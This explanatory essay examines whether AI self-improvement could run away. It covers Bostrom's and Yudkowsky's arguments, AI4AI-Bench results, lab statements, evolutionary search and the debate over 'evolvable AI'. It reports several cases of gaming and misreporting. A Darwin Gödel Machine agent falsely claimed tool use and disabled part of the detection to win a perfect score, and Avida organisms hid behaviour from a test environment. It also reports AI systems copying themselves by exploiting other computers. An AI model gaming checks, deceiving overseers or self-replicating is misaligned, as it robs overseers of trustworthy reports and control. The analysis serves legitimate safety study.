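Safety researchers worry about a system that improves its general ability, including its ability to improve itself, faster than people can check the changes. Such a system may also alter its own aims. The meta agents in Hyperagents got better at improving other agents, but they worked on a few fixed tasks with a frozen language model, and progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations.

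### The argument for a runaway

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the question as one about returns on investment. A system uses its ability to improve itself, then uses the ability it gains to improve itself again. Whether this runs away depends on how much each round returns, which is the gain ratio r from the previous section. Yudkowsky expects high returns, partly because he sees no sign in human evolution that gains in intelligence became harder to find.

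The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), writes the speed of the process as

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Beyond a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows with the system's ability. The rate of improvement is then proportional to I/R, where I is ability and R is recalcitrance. If R is constant, ability doubles at regular intervals. If R rises in proportion to I, ability grows by the same amount every year, and if R rises faster than that, progress slows. An intelligence explosion therefore requires both low recalcitrance and a system that can do its own research.

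Bostrom expects a capable system to protect its final aims when it rewrites itself, because a successor with different aims would do less to achieve the current ones. On this view, the main danger is that a badly chosen aim becomes permanent. Evolutionary search does not protect aims in this way, so a variant with a different aim survives if it scores well.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses the risks of open-ended searches, which keep producing new kinds of things instead of solving one set problem. It describes a tension between control and creativity, because the freedom that lets a search find something nobody had thought of also makes its results hard to predict or restrict. The argument applies even without runaway self-improvement or superhuman ability. Clune later helped design the Darwin Gödel Machine, which gives up much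 of that freedom because people choose the benchmark that scores its agents, though the agents can still branch in many directions.

### Why the gains might run out

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence is only one of many limits on progress, so once it stops being the main limit, another takes its place. The chip industry provides some evidence for this. Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), calculated that keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling at its usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This supports his argument only up to a point, because adding researchers did keep the doubling going, and companies could add AI researchers much faster than human ones.

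Experiments also take time to run, however quickly someone thinks of them. In the benchmark *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent has 4 hours to rewrite a training program, which then runs for up to 12 hours. If the agent finished instantly, a full 16-hour cycle would still take 12 hours, so research would be only a third faster. Running more experiments at once would help, but that requires more chips.

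Chi and colleagues accept that some kinds of improvement run out. Faster low-level code eventually reaches the limits of the hardware. Training data comes from a finite stock of human text, and halving the remaining error takes several times more data each time. But they argue that a better training algorithm is different because it benefits every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent.

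That is a good reason to study training algorithms, but it doesn't show that gains compound. Although a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for later training runs, it doesn't necessarily make the next algorithm easier to find.

### What designers could change, and what the systems can't yet do

Designers could lift some of the restrictions on evolved agents with a few lines of code, for example by letting the meta agent in Hyperagents edit the evaluator. But a system needs a reliable signal to improve. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked such signals from formal proof checkers, the strongest, down to a model's own opinion of its work. They found that systems with stronger signals tended to improve more. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. By 2026 nearly all new systems for revising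 a model's output used an external check, which Chen and colleagues describe as a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability.

Designers therefore choose whether a system controls its own evaluator, but only a capable system could use that control well. A present-day agent that wrote its own tests would be more likely to stall, or to collect meaningless points, than to begin runaway self-improvement.

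Programs can also already invent new tasks in a narrow setting. POET, a 2019 program that Clune and Lehman helped to create, invents obstacle courses for simulated walkers while it trains them. Deciding which research problems are worth solving is much harder. Chen and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from checking answers, because even a perfect way to check answers wouldn't help anyone choose which problems to work on.

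The language model stays frozen mostly because of design choices and money. SIA-W and population-based training already change a model's weights, but training a leading model from scratch takes far more chips than any of these experiments used. An agent could get that many chips only if its developers provided them or if it were capable of obtaining them without permission.

The largest gap in ability is in general competence. An agent that edits a few thousand lines of Python and gets a score back within hours has not shown that it can run a research programme for months, notice that the goal was badly chosen and start again. Better language models may close part of this gap without any progress in evolutionary search. Designers' restrictions would then matter more, because the system could do more without them.

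### Can agents design better training algorithms?

AI4AI-Bench tests one of the abilities that runaway self-improvement would need. Chi and colleagues chose ten research repositories, each with a different kind of method for producing a model, such as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for image generation, or removing weights from a finished model. An AI agent works on one Nvidia B300 chip and can test its ideas on a faster substitute for the final evaluation. It submits only code. The researchers run that code from scratch and score the resulting model with a fixed evaluator that the agent can't access.

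To combine ten different measures, they put each on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that knows nothing about the task scores 0, the repository's original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. Between the last two,

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the remaining distance to perfection).

The weight-removal task measures perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better and equals 1 when it predicts perfectly. One submission lowered it from 53.4 to 16.2. On the benchmark's logarithmic scale, this is a fall from 3.98 to 2.79, or 30 per cent of the distance to zero, so the score is 0.37.

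The researchers tested six combinations of language model and agent software, most of them at several levels of reasoning effort, in 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.250, and GPT-5.6 Luna did worst with 0.117. In 124 attempts, the agent made the repository's result worse.

These scores understate how well the agents did, because no model can predict ordinary text perfectly and so no agent can reach the top of the scale. The benchmark also has no human comparison, and a skilled researcher given the same 4 hours might score 0.2 or 0.6. It does show that agents sometimes beat a working algorithm using equal computation, but often fail to.

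Of the 263 submissions in which agents changed anything, 141 left the way the model learns alone and adjusted things like running time, saved checkpoints and hyperparameters. The other 122 changed the learning itself, such as its objective, update rule or data. Their average score was 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the 141. This doesn't prove that the deeper changes caused the higher scores, because agents with more reasoning effort made such changes more often and may have done better work generally. The share of submissions with deeper changes rose from 8 per cent at the lowest effort to 64 per cent at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

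AI4AI-Bench tests only a single step of improvement. Nobody used the improved algorithms to train a better agent and then gave that agent the same tasks, so even much higher scores would not show recursive self-improvement. The benchmark also involves no evolutionary search unless an agent sets one up during its 4 hours.

Chi and colleagues mention a direct comparison between the older methods and autoresearch, a project in which a language-model agent repeatedly edits a training program and tests each version for five minutes. The agent may change anything in the program, but its edits behaved much like a search for good settings, and it did worse than CMA-ES (the 2001 evolution strategy) and TPE (a standard statistical method). When the useful changes are mostly to numbers, a formula for choosing numbers can still beat an agent that can rewrite the whole program.

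### What the laboratories report

Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI development. This does not rule out a smaller or shorter speed-up.

Google made a stronger claim two months later. Koray Kavukcuoglu, head of Google DeepMind since August, discussed recursive self-improvement in a podcast episode the laboratory released on 19 November (Google DeepMind, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), he said that AI agents already control part of the computing resources for developing the next Gemini models and run experiments with those resources. He also said that the laboratory was still far from a complete loop, in which a system develops successive models without people.

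Ten days later, in an interview with the Financial Times, Kavukcuoglu credited advances in recursive self-improvement for Gemini 4's recent gains and the faster pace of releases. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Google intends to keep human oversight because of concerns about losing control.

The statement matters because it comes from the person in charge, but outsiders can't check it. Google has not disclosed what share of its computing resources the agents control, or how much of the improvement came from them. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* notes that Kavukcuoglu gave no details of the method. He also attributed much of the progress to investments DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier. Google was trying to catch up with its rivals, so it also had a commercial reason to describe its methods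 as a breakthrough.

It is also unclear how much of this is evolutionary search. AlphaEvolve, which Xataka cites as a precedent, keeps a population of programs and slightly reduced Gemini's training time. An agent that runs experiments may just try one idea after another, as a human researcher does. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, evolutionary program discovery and "AI scientists" form a single category, with 139 of the 1,250 papers. Evolutionary search is one way to automate AI research, and no public evidence suggests that it is the main one.

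### When selection finds the errors in a score

An evolutionary search can cause trouble without runaway self-improvement. Selection favours any candidate that scores well, including one that exploits a mistake in the evaluator. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 contains a trick that earns full marks without solving the problem. A search that tries 10 candidates has about a 1 per cent chance of finding the trick, but one that tries 5,000 has a chance of over 99 per cent. Selection then spreads the trick to many descendants. A language model that can read the surrounding code may need far fewer attempts to find it.

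Researchers knew about this long before they used language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Lehman, Clune, Misevic and many others, collects cases from dozens of laboratories. In one, an evolutionary algorithm had to repair a sorting program. It produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the test because nothing in an empty list is out of order.

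In another case, Charles Ofria wanted to prevent digital organisms in Avida from evolving faster reproduction, so he tested every new mutant in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction sped up anyway. The organisms had evolved to react to the test environment's particular inputs by not reproducing there, so they passed the test. Ofria then made the inputs match those outside. The organisms evolved to use their faster methods randomly, only some of the time, so some still passed.

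These organisms were short programs with no understanding of the test. They passed it because selection removed the ones that failed. The cases are anecdotes that researchers thought worth reporting, so they show what can happen but not how often.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported a modern case in their work on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Agents sometimes falsely reported using a tool, such as one for running tests, and the researchers set the system to reduce these false reports. One agent got a perfect score by disabling part of the detection instead of fixing the problem. Some forty years earlier, a EURISKO heuristic had exploited a similar weakness when it received credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

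AIDE² selects on hidden scores, which makes gaming harder but doesn't help if the hidden scores share a flaw with the visible ones. AIDE85's patch to a scoring script was harmless, but it shows that evolved code can reach the scoring code when nobody meant to allow it.

AI4AI-Bench has a stricter separation, because only source code passes from the agent to the final test. But Chi and colleagues made the scores finely graded partly so that developers could use them as rewards for training agents. That training would push an agent to exploit any error in the benchmark, and the benchmark would no longer be an independent check on that agent.

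### Breeders and ecosystems

People choose the score in all these cases. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 PNAS paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, considers what might happen if people didn't. It defines evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In the paper's "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which variants reproduce. In its "ecosystem" scenario, selection comes from an open environment, where the variants that spread best become common whether or not anyone wants them.

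Their main example of an ecosystem is Tierra, an artificial-life program from around 1990. Its digital organisms copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, with no fitness function. According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, some organisms evolved into parasites that saved effort by using their neighbours to reproduce. Hosts then became resistant, and other organisms evolved to exploit the parasites.

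Müller and colleagues also argue that imperfect control over reproduction selects for ways to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If two variants copy themselves equally fast, but a filter blocks 99 per cent of the first variant's copies and only 90 per cent of the second's, the second leaves ten times as many surviving copies. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, therefore calls for central human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". Such control would be very difficult to impose on models whose weights anyone can already download.

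The philosopher Maarten Boudry rightly disputes Müller and colleagues' description of the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents have descendants. The agents also don't spread on their own, because the search program picks the parents and starts the children.

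Boudry compares AI development to domestication, in which breeders generally produce obedient animals. Müller and colleagues reply that farmers selected for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system escape control. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which have become far better than any person at chess without becoming harder to control. But chess skill is useful only in chess, while a coding agent's skill at editing software could also be used on the software that monitors and scores it.

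The comparison with domestication has another weakness. Breeders get only what they select for, and the evolved coding agents were selected mainly for benchmark results. SICA's score also includes cost and time, but not how easy the agent is to control. Boudry notes that companies retrain models that behave badly in public, which selects for good behaviour. But this selection acts on behaviour that people notice, so it can also favour faults that are hard to see, as Ofria's test did.

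*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) points out that developers have to judge complex systems by how they behave, and that behavioural tests can miss rare disasters. If an agent completes 300 test tasks without a serious failure, its developers can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. An evolutionary search that scores each candidate on a few hundred tasks can't select against failures this rare.

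The two sides also disagree about how close AI is to forming an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues argue that many people already copy, modify and select open models, which looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that medieval farmers also bred crops without central control, and that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI evolves in one selfish direction. Each description fits part of the evidence. A platform that keeps whichever chatbot holds people's attention longest is a breeder in Boudry's sense, but it may end up with manipulative chatbots that nobody asked for.

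An ecosystem also requires systems that copy themselves. The Brighter Side of News reports that the original paper described known agents as unable to fully replicate themselves. By July, the reply to Boudry cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. For natural selection to have much effect, copies must also keep finding computers to run on and pass on variations that affect how well they spread.

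Boudry accepts that AI systems may one day reproduce without supervision and supports measures to prevent it. He expects a long contest with no final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Müller and colleagues think a possible collapse of society justifies acting before the evidence is complete. Boudry's precedent is reassuring only if defenders can keep up, and computer viruses have not been able to redesign themselves the way a coding agent might.

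*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. It proposes assessing whether the whole system around a model can evolve, as well as what the model can do. The Darwin Gödel Machine already has inheritance, variation and selection. For such a system, the most useful things to measure would be whether an agent can start a copy of itself without the program that runs the search, and whether that copy keeps running after people shut the program down.
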